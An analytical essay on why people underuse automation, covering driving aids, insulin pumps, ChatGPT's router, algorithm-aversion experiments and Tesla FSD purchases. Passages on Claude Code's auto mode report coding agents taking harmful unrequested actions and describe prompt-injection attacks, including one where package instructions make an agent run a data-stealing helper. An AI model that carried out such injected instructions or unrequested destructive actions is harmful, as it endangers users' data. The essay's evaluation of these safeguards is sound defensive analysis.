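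The 50 who do nothing may have different reasons. Some don't know the feature exists, which is called a recognition error. Musk gave this kind of explanation for why so many Tesla owners had never tried FSD. Others know about it but have no strong preference. Still others would prefer the opposite setting, but not enough to go looking for it. The effort of switching deters them, as it did the helicopter operators in Kirlik's study.

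Speed warnings in cars show how strongly a default may affect use. Cox and colleagues checked these warnings as well as lane systems. According to the manual for one 2017 Mazda, the car left the factory with the speed limit displayed but the warnings turned off. Of the Mazdas they observed, 77% displayed the speed limit, but only 22% had visual warnings on and 2% had audible ones on. Honda delivered three of the five models in the study with visual warnings on, and a much higher share of Hondas had them on when observed.

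Across all makes that offered an audible speed warning, only 14% of cars had it on. Yet in an earlier survey by Reagan and Cicchino, more than 60% of drivers said they would keep such a warning on if they had one. The factory setting could explain part of that gap, and so could the difference between approving of a warning in a survey and hearing it every day.

ChatGPT is a larger example, although the feature here gives people better answers rather than more autonomy. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before responding, which makes them slower but better at hard questions. Until August 2025, people who wanted one had to pick it from a menu, where names such as GPT-4o and o3 gave little clue to the difference. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced a router, a program that decides whether a question needs reasoning.

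Within days, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the share of Plus subscribers using a reasoning model each day had risen from 7% to 24%, and the share of free users from under 1% to 7%. Many of those who started using one had probably not known which model to choose or had not thought choosing worth the trouble. It is unlikely that so many people came to trust reasoning models in less than a week.

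But besides adding the router, OpenAI had just released a new model, removed older ones from the menu and begun raising subscribers' limits on reasoning. Curiosity about GPT-5 may also have pushed up use in the first few days. Altman's figures don't separate people who asked for reasoning from those whose questions the router sent to a reasoning model, so someone who had never heard of such models could now be counted as a daily user.

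### When a default raises use too far

Getting more people to use a feature is an improvement only if they use it where it helps. Suppose someone asks 100 questions, and reasoning would help with 25 of them. Each useful answer adds 3 points, and each needless wait subtracts 1.

| Who chooses | Questions sent to reasoning | Of which useful | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | 7 | 7 | 21 |
| A good router | 24 | 15 | 36 |
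| A poor router | 24 | 9 | 12 |

Both routers more than triple the use of reasoning, but the poor one leaves the user worse off than before. In December 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI was removing the router for users on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan, who would again get the faster model unless they selected reasoning themselves.

A feature can also be on while its user works against it. Nefs describes people in closed-loop mode who enter meals they haven't eaten to get extra insulin from the pump. Many hesitate to tell their doctors. The pump records those hours as closed-loop time, although the user has partly overridden the algorithm.

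Anthropic has some evidence that its new default is safer as well as more convenient. It examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But these figures don't account for how often each kind of session was flagged. If the systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, such actions would be slightly more common in auto mode, at 0.072% of sessions against 0.063%.

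The auto mode users in that comparison had also chosen it, before it became the default. Since August, its users have included people who never chose it and may not realise that Claude no longer asks before most actions. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, but someone who doesn't know that auto mode is on may expect Claude to ask first.

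## When do people refuse automation that would serve them better?

Product data seldom show how a person and a machine would each have done at the same task. In a laboratory, researchers can give both the same questions, tell the person which did better, and then ask which one they want to bet on. In several such experiments, most people bet on themselves even though the machine was better.

### Betting against a better machine

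Dzindolet and colleagues describe experiments from the late 1990s in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 photographs of army land. Roughly half of the photographs contained a soldier, and each photograph appeared for about three-quarters of a second. The students said whether they had seen a soldier and how sure they were. Then they saw the answer from an automated aid, which they understood to be a computer routine that scanned the picture for contrasts suggesting a person.

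At the end, some of the students learned how many errors they and the aid had made. They then chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the aid's in ten randomly chosen trials, at $0.50 in cafeteria coupons per correct answer. Of the students who had learned that the aid was far better, 81% chose their own answers. In a similar experiment by Moes and colleagues, 67% ignored the aid after learning that it had made half as many errors as they had.

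If a student was right 80% of the time and the aid 90%, betting on the aid would have been worth only 50 cents more on average, which some students may have been happy to give up. One wrote that it seemed fairer for the coupons to depend on their own performance, and others felt a moral obligation to rely on themselves. In one experiment, 44% of the students whose aid was another person gave this kind of reason, compared with 17% of those whose aid was a machine, so this reluctance was not specific to machines.

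The problem seemed to reverse in another version of the experiment, where students saw the aid's answer before giving their own and could take as long as they liked to decide. Their error rate was 0.27 when the aid was wrong and 0.13 when it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues conclude that the students were more likely to err by following the aid than by ignoring it, and attribute this to automation bias, the habit of accepting an automated cue instead of looking for oneself.

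However, those are error rates, and the aid was right more often than it was wrong. Students worked with an aid that was 60%, 75% or 90% accurate. Applying the two rates to 200 photographs at each level gives these approximate totals:

| Aid's accuracy | Student errors when the aid was wrong | Student errors when the aid was right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 22 | 16 |
| 75% | 14 | 20 |
| 90% | 5 | 23 |

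With the best aid, more than four-fifths of the errors would have come from photographs the aid had judged correctly. Some photographs the aid got wrong were probably also hard for people, which would raise the 0.27 even if no one relied on the aid too much. So the result is weaker evidence of misuse than it first appears.

The two versions of the experiment also measured different decisions. In the first, the students made a single bet on ten answers, while in the second they could accept or reject the aid's verdict on each photograph. People with autonomy features make both kinds of decision. Turning on a driving system or letting a coding agent run unattended is like making the bet, and answering an agent's permission request is like judging one photograph with the aid's verdict in view. The same person could therefore be too reluctant to hand over a whole job and too quick to approve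 each step of it.

### Misjudging the odds or ignoring them

*Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* describes several causes of disuse. An operator may fail to notice that there is a choice, or may misjudge which option is better (an appraisal error). An operator may also know which option has the better expected outcome and still choose the other. The paper calls this an action error, and later work calls it an intent error.

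Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time and two operators, Nadia and Tom, are each right 80% of the time. Nadia turns the aid down because she believes she is right 95% of the time, which is an appraisal error. Tom knows the true figures but turns it down because he doesn't want a machine to do his job. Showing Nadia her results might change her mind, but this is unlikely to work on Tom because he has already seen his results.

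The students who bet on themselves had also seen their results, but their choices were not necessarily all intent errors. In one of the experiments, 23% of the participants explained that they did not trust the aid as much as they trusted themselves. Some may have thought that their score was unlucky or that they would improve. Dzindolet and colleagues report that in a later experiment, students were less likely to reject the aid when they received feedback on its superior performance after each photograph, at the end, or both. The feedback would not have helped if every refusal had been an intent error.

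The students who misjudged the odds do not seem to have started with a low opinion of machines. Before one experiment, students who knew their aid would be imperfect expected about 14 errors in 200 trials from an automated aid and 46 from a human one. Dzindolet and colleagues suspect that people mainly overrate themselves, as they do in many other settings.

Whether an intent error is a mistake depends on what the person wants. Tom earns less by refusing the aid, but he isn't mistaken if doing the work himself is worth that much to him. The same goes for an owner who leaves a driving system off because driving is fun, or a lawyer who avoids an accurate agent because its rare mistakes would bring a heavier penalty. An experiment that pays only for correct answers will count all these choices as errors.

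### Trust compared with self-confidence

Lee and Moray found that operators' use of automation depended on how much they trusted it compared with how confident they were in their own ability. Their participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. They could easily switch each of the plant's three subsystems between manual and automatic control. One subsystem failed from time to time.

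According to Dzindolet and colleagues, participants rarely changed how they ran a subsystem during a session, even after it had failed. Some people tended to use manual control and others automatic. This is surprising because Lee and Moray also found that trust drops after a fault and recovers slowly, and use should drop and recover with it.

A possible explanation lies in the model that accounted for most of the variation in use. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) explains that the model combined trust and self-confidence with each operator's bias towards manual or automatic control. If people seldom switch between the two, their standing biases could account for much of the variation, so the model's good fit doesn't show that each person's use closely followed changes in their trust. In a further experiment, the biases matched the operators' general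 attitudes towards automation.

This inertia makes long periods of non-use harder to interpret. A driver who has left a system off for six months may have decided against it in the first week and never reconsidered.

### What people conclude from a machine's mistakes

The best-known experiments on people mistakenly refusing automation come from forecasting. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to play an admissions officer and predict from business school students' applications how successful the students had been. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information. Participants were first randomly assigned to see the results of 15 of their own forecasts, 15 of the model's, both, or neither. They then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within 5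 percentiles of the truth.

The model outperformed people in all five studies. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the admissions task, and 90% to 97% larger in a task of ranking US states by airline passenger numbers. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not. This was true even in the groups that saw both the human and model results, where 83% of participants had seen the model do better. When the researchers counted only that 83%, the difference was still statistically significant in three of the four studies that tested it.

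Dietvorst and colleagues called this tendency algorithm aversion and attributed it to how people respond to mistakes. In their first study, participants with no experience of the model rated their confidence in it at 3.04 out of 5, while those who had seen only its results rated it at 2.49. Although people made larger errors than the model, seeing their own results lowered their confidence in themselves only from 2.70 to 2.47, which was not a statistically significant drop.

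Participants had some reason to be disappointed in the model. In the first study, its forecasts would have earned an average of $1.78 out of a possible $10, so it missed by more than 5 percentiles over 80% of the time. But participants were wrong to think they would do better, since their own forecasts would have earned $1.38.

Lower confidence in the model only partly explained why people rejected it. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human forecaster chose the human, especially if they had seen the model's results. Participants also seemed more willing to choose the model when the alternative was someone else's forecasts rather than their own, although that comparison is between separate studies. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion may be stronger in people whose work the algorithm threatens to replace. If so, an experienced programmer might resist a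 coding agent more than a manager who has never written code would.

Self-confidence also affected whether people chose the model. In one study, some participants were paid for forecasts within 20 percentiles of the truth instead of 5, which made payment much easier to earn. They became more confident in their own forecasts and less likely to choose the model, while their confidence in the model stayed about the same.

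### Aversion or appreciation?

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point to people's everyday use of search engines, spell-checkers, and automated film and music recommendations, which seems at odds with a general distrust of algorithms. They conclude that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement.

The two findings conflict less than their names suggest. People seem to start with a high opinion of algorithms and lose some of it when they see them make mistakes. In the 2015 experiments, most participants who knew nothing about the model's performance chose it over human forecasts. Students in the soldier experiments also expected an automated aid to make less than a third as many errors as a human one. A search engine's mistakes may also be harder to notice, because users don't see the best possible results afterwards.

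A willingness to take risks could also explain some refusals. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes later research by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti suggesting that people will take risks for a chance at exceptional accuracy, rather than disliking algorithms as such. Suppose a model is always off by 10 points, while a person is exactly right half the time and off by 30 points the rest. The model has the lower average error, 10 points against 15, but someone who cares mainly about being exactly right would choose the person. That choice would be a mistake only if a large error mattered to them more than they realised.

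Experienced Claude Code users run the agent without manual approval about twice as often as beginners, which is the opposite of what we would expect if mistakes put people off. They may be the people who weren't put off by early mistakes, but they have also had hundreds of sessions in which to see what the agent does well, and they can step in when it goes wrong. Participants in the 2015 experiments, by contrast, saw at most 15 of the model's forecasts and then had to accept all or none of the next ones.

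### The effect of a little control

People are much more willing to use an algorithm when they can correct it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to predict high school students' percentile scores on a maths test. Participants could use a model's forecasts, and knew the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. If they chose the model, some had to accept its forecasts unchanged, while others could make limited changes.

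| What participants could do if they chose the model | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| **First study, 288 people in a university laboratory** | |
| Change nothing | 32% |
| Overrule 10 of its 20 forecasts | 73% |
| Adjust every forecast by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| **Second study, 816 people online** | |
| Change nothing | 47% |
| Adjust every forecast by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| Adjust every forecast by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
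| Adjust every forecast by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

Nearly as many people agreed to use the forecasts when they could adjust them by up to 2 percentiles as when they could adjust them by up to 10, even though a change of 2 can do very little to correct a forecast that is off by 17.5. Those limited to 2 percentiles changed the forecasts by an average of only 1.33. Participants seemed to want some control over the outcome rather than a lot of it.

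Participants also made better forecasts when they could adjust the model's. Adjusting a good model's forecasts often makes them worse, but in these studies it reduced accuracy much less than rejecting the model altogether. In a third study, people who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process, more likely to believe that the model was better than they were, and more likely to choose an algorithm afterwards.

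Part of what looks like distrust may be an objection to giving up all control at once. A carmaker might get more drivers to use a system by letting them adjust its speed slightly, even if this didn't make the system safer. A driver who often makes small corrections may distrust the system, or may be willing to use it only because it allows them.

These participants made their choice for money in a task with no danger. The researchers also limited how much harm an adjustment could do, whereas no such limit applies to a driver who turns the wheel at the wrong moment.

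### Responding too little to a better machine

People can also use an aid willingly and still rely on it too little. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) tested how well 127 people distinguished a signal from noise with and without a diagnostic aid. The study varied the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty, and compared each person's results with those of the best possible strategy. Everyone could have done better by relying on the aid more efficiently, and the shortfall was greatest when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest.

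A person with a fixed level of caution gives up more accuracy as a machine improves. This happens, for example, if they are right 70% of the time and, when they disagree with an aid, follow it half the time without being able to tell who is right.

| | Aid right 75% of the time | Aid right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Person follows the aid in half of the disagreements | 72.5% right | 82.5% right |
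| Person always follows the aid | 75% right | 95% right |
| Accuracy lost | 2.5 points | 12.5 points |

The person is no more cautious than before, but the same caution now does five times as much harm. A habit that made sense with an early version of a product can therefore become a serious mistake a few updates later. In the soldier experiments, too, students who saw the aid's verdict first relied on it about as much when it was 60% accurate as when it was 90% accurate. They had learned its accuracy only at the start, so regular feedback might have changed this.

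Language models make the problem harder because one system does so many kinds of work. Biswas and colleagues found that participants were slow to revise their estimates of a simulated AI's accuracy, and that self-confidence affected decisions to delegate much less than those estimates did. In Lee and Moray's plant, both trust and self-confidence affected decisions. People who generally tend to trust automation gave higher estimates of its accuracy before they had any evidence.

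Someone could lower their estimate of an AI's accuracy only slightly after a mistake and still decide to stop using it. Slow learning could therefore coexist with algorithm aversion, in which people react too strongly to mistakes. Biswas's team tracked estimates of accuracy, while Dietvorst's team also looked at whether participants chose to use the model. Dietvorst's participants rejected it more often than their stated confidence alone would explain.

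A bad experience with one product may also make people less willing to use others. Biswas and colleagues cite work by Richardson and others in which poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones. A driver might leave a good steering system off because of an irritating lane warning in a previous car. Neither experiment shows how people treat an agent they have paid for and used for months. Biswas's participants each made about 30 decisions, and the AI's answers were scripted.

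### Who catches a dangerous command?

Programmers who approve a coding agent's actions by hand rely on their own ability to spot a dangerous one. Anthropic tested that ability before making auto mode the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary permission request, though approving it had no real effect.

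The testers rejected the command in only 13.6% of cases, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's figures for how often the two disagreed make it possible to fill in the rest:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

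The testers stopped six of the 116 dangerous commands that got past the classifier, or about 5% (bottom right of the table). Requiring their approval as well would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, but it would have interrupted the testers for every safe command.

Testers also caught a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% of those that appeared early to about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, although testers who approved requests quickly may also have reached the fiftieth one more often than those who read each one.

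Someone who avoids auto mode because they think their own review is safer may therefore be making an appraisal error by overestimating their own attention. If they review commands as the testers did, they will let through nearly eight times as many dangerous ones as the classifier would. The two settings would be equally risky only if the agent attempted nearly eight times as many dangerous commands in auto mode.

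That comparison may be unfair to careful programmers. The testers worked in a specially built environment on code that wasn't theirs, so they had nothing to lose by clicking "approve". A developer whose own customer database is at risk would probably read more closely, but would need to catch more than 89% of dangerous commands to beat the classifier. The study also comes from the company that sells the product. The study's headline figure leaves out how often the classifier blocks safe commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a blocked action, but that figure doesn't separate necessary blocks from needless ones.

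Anthropic avoided the artificial setting by comparing flagged real sessions, and found that serious unrequested harm was more common with manual approval than in auto mode. An AI model graded each session on how explicitly the user had requested the action and how severe the harm was, with 7 out of 10 meaning damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Manual approval did worse at every severity level tested. But the result depends on the model's judgment of what users wanted, and the sessions came only from people who had agreed to share their data.

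The software developer Simon Willison accepts that asking people to approve a constant stream of actions doesn't keep them safe, but points out that the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison also wants more independent confirmation that it protects against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, made 720 such attacks on recent Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Against recent models with permission checks switched off, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the classifier can have added very little protection in that test.

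Willison worries about an attack that would look harmless to both a classifier and a person. A software package's instructions could tell the agent to fetch some files with a helper program before running the tests, and that program could then steal the user's data. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop this, and prefers to run agents where they cannot reach data or tools that could do harm. A programmer who does this faces much less risk with or without auto mode, and can let the agent work without approving each step.

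## Does buying a feature show that the buyer trusts it?

People sometimes pay for things they hardly use, such as gym memberships, without having any doubts about them. An unused autonomy feature therefore doesn't show that the buyer has become disappointed in it or lost trust in it since the purchase. It would be stronger evidence of such a change if people bought these features only when they expected to use them.

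### Gym members who stay at home

DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006), in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, matched the billing records of 7,752 members of three New England health clubs with a log of their visits. Members could pay monthly with automatic renewal, yearly, or by the visit. At the two larger clubs, the unsubsidized monthly fee was $70 to $85, and a ten-visit pass cost $100.

The 866 people who started on an unsubsidised monthly contract paid an average of about $75 a month over their first six months and went 4.4 times a month. That comes to $17.27 a visit, compared with $10 using the pass. Four out of five would have saved money with the pass. Those who joined before October 1997 spent an average of $1,423 during their membership, of which $614 was overpayment.

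Gym members who paid the flat fee probably expected to go more often than they did. The researchers surveyed 48 people at a Californian shopping mall, and the gym members among them predicted 9.5 visits in the coming month. Members of the three clubs averaged 4.17. The survey was small and covered different people, but someone who went 9.5 times a month would be right to pay the flat fee. When the researchers asked people to assume they would go only five times a month, 30 of the 48 preferred the ten-visit pass.

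DellaVigna and Malmendier's leading explanation is that people overestimate their future self-control. Economists model this by multiplying everything in the future by a factor *β*, which is below 1 for someone who gives the present extra weight. Suppose *β* is 0.7, and a gym visit takes 8 units of effort on the day and brings 10 units of benefit later. A month ahead, the effort and the benefit are both in the future, so the visit is worth 0.7 × (10 − 8) = 1.4 and the person plans to go. On the day, the effort counts in full and the visit is worth 0.7 × 10 − 8 = −1, so they stay home. People who don't foresee this change will buy a membership for visits they never make.

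The same mistake can delay cancellation. On average, monthly members' contracts ended more than two full months after their last visit, and the delay cost them $187. In the researchers' simulations, people with a *β* of 0.7 who were unaware of their bias put off cancelling for about that long. People who knew about their bias cancelled within about two weeks, even with a *β* of 0.5.

Some members may have chosen the flat fee to push themselves into going, but that wouldn't explain why people predicted twice as many visits as members made. Pressure from sales staff is harder to rule out, and DellaVigna and Malmendier accept that it could explain most of their findings.

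Closed-loop insulin pumps are like a gym in that users have to put up with finger pricks and alarms now, but much of the health benefit comes later. A coding agent that takes a weekend to set up properly also requires effort up front. Supervised driving fits the comparison less well because the driver gets the relief right away, but a buyer might still expect to learn the system sooner than they do.

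### Wanting more features before use than after

Buyers can also misjudge what they will want from a product. Thompson, Hamilton and Rust (2005), in *Feature Fatigue*, ran three studies in which people evaluated or used web-based products with different numbers of features. Participants knew that extra features would make a product harder to use, but most still chose the version with more features. This held even when they picked each feature themselves.

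Using the product changed participants' preferences. According to the Smith School of Business (2006), where the researchers worked, 66% preferred the model with the most features before use, but 56% preferred a simpler one afterwards. *Which Features Increase Customer Retention?*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a comparison in which people initially leaned towards a video player with 21 features over one with seven. After doing some tasks, users of the 21-feature player were less satisfied than users of the simpler one, and less likely to say they would choose the same player again.

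Thompson and colleagues explain this by saying that people think mainly about what a product can do before they use it, and care more about how easy it is to use afterwards. A car buyer comparing lists of driver-assistance functions is at the first stage. The comparison isn't perfect, because the extra buttons on a video player give the user more to do, while an autonomy feature is supposed to give them less.

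*Prior Valuation Bias* (2022) is closer to the case of paying for a new capability and then abandoning it. It describes an experiment in which people playing a game could buy an additional set of controls. On average, they were willing to pay more than they could reasonably hope to win back through higher scores. Those who bought the controls soon stopped using them, before they had practiced enough to benefit, and ended up with lower payoffs than people who hadn't upgraded. A record of their play would have shown a paid-for feature going unused, even though it worked.

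### When occasional use is worth the fee

Low use can also be what a sensible buyer expected. Suppose a driver pays $99 a month for FSD and uses it only for two three-hour drives each month. If the relief from driving is worth $20 an hour, after allowing for the effort of supervision, the two drives are worth $120 and the driver gains $21. If the driver spends 30 hours a month at the wheel, FSD is on for only 20% of that time.

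A feature can be worth paying for even in months when its owner never uses it. Its option value is the value of having it available before knowing whether one will need it. Suppose the driver makes four long drives in half of the months and none in the others, and can't predict which. The average benefit is still $120 a month, so a year-round subscription is worth $252 a year after fees, even though usage records would show no use in six of the twelve months.

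This argument depends on how easily the driver can start and stop paying. If they could subscribe on the morning of a long trip and cancel afterwards, they would pay in only six months of the year and gain $846 instead of $252. Option value therefore explains an unused feature well if the owner bought it outright, but less well if they pay monthly. A monthly subscriber may just have put off cancelling, as the gym members did.

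### Paying for a capability that doesn't exist yet

Many people bought FSD outright for what it might later be able to do. Bove reports that Musk used to call it an "appreciating asset" that people should buy early because the price would rise as the software improved. The price rose from $5,000 at launch to $15,000 in 2022, then fell to $8,000 in 2024.

A buyer could reasonably pay early even if they thought the project would probably fail. For example, they might see a 40% chance that the car will one day drive itself, which would be worth $20,000 to them, and a 60% chance that they will get nothing useful.

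| | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Buy now for $5,000 | 40% × $20,000 − $5,000 = $3,000 |
| Wait, and pay $15,000 if it works | 40% × ($20,000 − $15,000) = $2,000 |
| Wait, and pay $8,000 if it works | 40% × ($20,000 − $8,000) = $4,800 |

Buying now is better than waiting if the buyer expects the price to reach $15,000, and worse if the buyer expects it to be only $8,000. Either way, the purchase doesn't show that the buyer trusts the software in the car today or plans to use it soon.

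South Korean owners who bought Tesla's FSD option had little to use for years. In a lawsuit filed in 2024, 88 of them complained that Tesla had sold the option there since 2017 without delivering it. Claims Journal's *South Korean Court Rejects Tesla Owners' Lawsuit Seeking 'Full Self-Driving' Refunds* (2026) reports that the court ruled against them in October. It found that Tesla had supplied some of the functions and had not promised full autonomy, and that buyers had known the other functions could take a long time. By both the owners' account and the court's, buyers had paid for functions that were not yet in the car.

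An American case shows how hard it is to infer beliefs from a purchase. According to Futurism, Tom LoSavio, a retired lawyer, paid $8,000 for FSD with a Model S in 2017 and later sued Tesla for misleading buyers. A judge allowed thousands of Californian buyers to sue together because they had probably seen Tesla's claim that its cars had the hardware for full self-driving. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that an appeals court reversed this decision in October 2026 because what each buyer had seen before paying raised too many individual questions. The court did not rule on whether Tesla had misled anyone, and the case continues.

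Some buyers paid for FSD on a computer that can't run it unsupervised. 快科技's *马斯克宣布允许特斯拉HW3老车主转移FSD* (2026) reports that Tesla introduced Hardware 3 in 2019 as sufficient for full autonomy, and that some owners paid $8,000 to $15,000 for FSD on it. In April 2026, Musk told investors that Hardware 3, which is in an estimated 4 million cars, could not run FSD without supervision. In December, he agreed to let these owners transfer FSD to a new car and get a discount, but gave no terms. Lambert's *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (2026) reports that Tesla doesn't plan to offer unsupervised FSD in customers' cars until around the second quarter of 2027.

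A Hardware 3 owner who leaves FSD off may have trusted Tesla's promise in 2019 and may be right not to trust the software their car runs now. *Elon Musk demands Tesla staff must now demonstrate self-driving tech to customers* (Hetzner, 2024) describes other early buyers as mostly enthusiasts who paid for the chance to test new technology. They may have used FSD a lot because they wanted to see where it failed.

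### Bundles and company licences

When a feature comes as part of a package, the purchase reflects how much the buyer values the whole package. A driver who would pay $1,800 for better seats and $300 for automated steering will buy a $2,000 package containing both, but would not pay $500 for the steering alone. An attach rate counts this driver the same as someone who bought the package for the steering.

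Tesla's Cybercab is an unusual bundle because autonomy is most of the product. In November 2026, Tesla began inviting some people to buy one for personal use at $29,990, plus a compulsory $299 a month for self-driving, according to 刘 (2026), in *特斯拉股东大会划重点*. Buyers can't decline the feature, so paying the monthly fee adds no evidence of trust beyond the purchase itself. But Tesla designed the Cybercab without a steering wheel or pedals, so someone who spends $29,990 on one is depending heavily on the system.

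The person who pays for a feature may also not be the person who uses it. Suppose a company buys 1,000 seats for an AI agent at $30 each a month, and each regular user saves time worth $150 a month. The company breaks even if 200 people use it regularly. A manager who expected 250 regular users would be right to buy a seat for everyone if there were no cheap way to find out in advance who those users would be. If the other 750 leave the agent alone, that isn't evidence they have lost faith in it. Renewing shows that the manager thinks the total benefit exceeds the bill, whatever most of the staff think of the agent.

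The decision to get a medical device can involve even more people. A clinician recommends an insulin pump, an insurer or health service often pays for it, and a parent may decide whether a child will wear it. Having a pump, as the adults in Nefs's account did, is therefore weak evidence that a patient wanted automated dosing.

A subsidy is less of a problem when the user still has to choose. Half of the gym members in DellaVigna and Malmendier's study had memberships linked to an employer, and most of them paid a reduced fee. Monthly members, including those with subsidies, went 4.33 times a month in their first six months, almost exactly as often as those who paid full price. But all of them had decided to join, unlike an employee who finds a new assistant installed on their computer.

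### Which purchases are evidence of trust?

A purchase is evidence of trust only to the extent that people who trust the system are more likely to buy it than people who don't. Suppose 50 of 100 car owners trust a driving system, 50 don't, and nobody changes their mind. If the feature comes with every car, all 100 have paid for it. If it costs extra, 30 of those who trust it and 20 of the others might buy it in advance, for the reasons above. The last two rows of the table show how many of these 50 buyers might still be paying six months later.

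| Decision | Payers who trust it | Payers who don't | Share of payers who trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundled with every car | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Bought before use | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| Renewed automatically | 28 | 14 | 67% |
| Renewed by an active choice | 24 | 4 | 86% |

The numbers above are invented, but the gym study supports the distinction between automatic and active renewal. Members on monthly contracts, which renewed unless they cancelled, went 4.36 times a month in their first six months and 3.63 times a month in the next six. Annual contracts expired unless the member signed up again. Unsubsidised members who started on an annual contract also went 4.36 times a month in their first year, but those who stayed for a second year went 5.98 times a month in that year. That second-year group had only 35 people, and much of the increase probably came from infrequent visitors choosing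 not to sign up again, rather than from anyone going more often.

When someone has used an autonomy feature for some months and chooses to pay for it again, without a reward or an order to use it, that is better evidence of trust than paying once, buying a bundle or receiving a company licence. An owner's first payment after GM's long free trial of Super Cruise could be better evidence than anything the owner did when buying the car. FSD's monthly subscribers also have regular chances to reconsider, but a subscription that continues because nobody cancelled it is weaker evidence than one the owner deliberately restarted.

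Even a deliberate renewal doesn't show how far the buyer's trust extends. The driver who pays $99 for two long trips a month may never trust the car in a city. Cancelling doesn't necessarily show distrust either, since a driver who starts working from home might cancel a system they trusted on every commute.

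## How can usage records tell the explanations apart?

Two people can use a system equally often, and as often as they should, even if only one of them chooses the right times to use it. Suppose Hana and Viktor each make 100 drives, and a driving system would be the better choice on 30 of them. Both switch it on for 30 drives. Hana picks the right 30, but Viktor picks at random, so he has it on for 9 drives where it is the better choice and 21 where it isn't.

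| | Hana | Viktor |
|---|---|---|
| Drives with the system on | 30 | 30 |
| Disuse (off when it would do better) | 0 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Misuse (on when it would do worse) | 0 of 70 | 21 of 70 |
| Share of use on good drives | 100% | 30% |
| Share of use on bad drives | 0% | 30% |
| Resolution (difference between the shares) | 100 points | 0 points |

Viktor makes 42 wrong choices, but his total is still exactly right because 21 are disuse and 21 are misuse. Anyone whose total is exactly right has equal numbers of the two, whether that means none of each or 30. Persuading Viktor to use the system more would increase his wrong choices. If he picked 60 drives at random, his disuse would fall to 12 drives but his misuse would double to 42, for a total of 54 wrong choices.

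This measure of resolution is simpler than Guo and colleagues' discrimination loss because it ignores how serious each mistake is. Someone still has to know which drives the system would have helped with. Even then, the result wouldn't show why Viktor left it off on 21 of them. He might distrust it, find it annoying or forget that he has it. To tell these reasons apart, a maker needs to see how his use changes when something else changes.

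### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations for non-use lead to different expectations:

| | Sound distrust | Mistaken distrust | Poor design | Purchase for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use by situation | Low only where the system does worse than the person | Low even where the system does better | Low where set-up and interruptions cost most, as on short trips | Low everywhere, or limited to the rare trips the owner bought it for |
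| After a visible failure | Falls in similar situations | Falls everywhere and recovers slowly | Little change | Little change, as there is little use to lose |
| After a capability gain | Rises where the system improved | Rises late or not at all | Little change | Little change, unless the owner was waiting for it |
| After an interface or default change | Little lasting change, as people switch back | A new default gets people to try it, and many keep it on | Rises quickly once interruptions fall | A new default raises recorded use, but a better interface does little |
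| With experience | Becomes more selective | Rises among those who try it | Falls as the annoyance builds up | Stops after an early trial, or never starts |

A single row of the table is rarely enough to identify the explanation. A rise in use after a new default fits several explanations, and many owners have more than one reason for leaving a feature off. The case that poor design explains low use of automation in the 670G insulin pump is fairly strong because two rows support it: use fell with experience, and the redesigned pump did better in a trial with the same people.

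Some changes also affect more than one column. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) describes a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. The developers wanted agents to be not only reliable but also bounded, observable and reversible before giving them more autonomy. Suppose a maker adds an undo button and use rises. The rise looks like a response to design, because the agent is no more capable than before. But the button also makes mistakes easier to undo, so a user who had good reason to consider the agent too risky would now have good reason to turn it on.

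Tesla's mileage tables show how hard it can be to read a capability gain from totals. Tesla attributes FSD's shift towards smaller roads to version 13, which it released at the end of 2024. The quarterly figures suggest a more complicated story:

| Quarter | FSD's share of all miles | Highways' share of FSD miles |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | 0.7% | 73% |
| Q2 2024 | 2.3% | 69% |
| Q3 2024 | 2.1% | 68% |
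| Q4 2024 | 3.8% | 66% |
| Q1 2025 | 5.7% | 64% |
| Q2 2025 | 6.3% | 63% |
| Q3 2025 | 8.2% | 63% |
| Q4 2025 | 9.1% | 62% |

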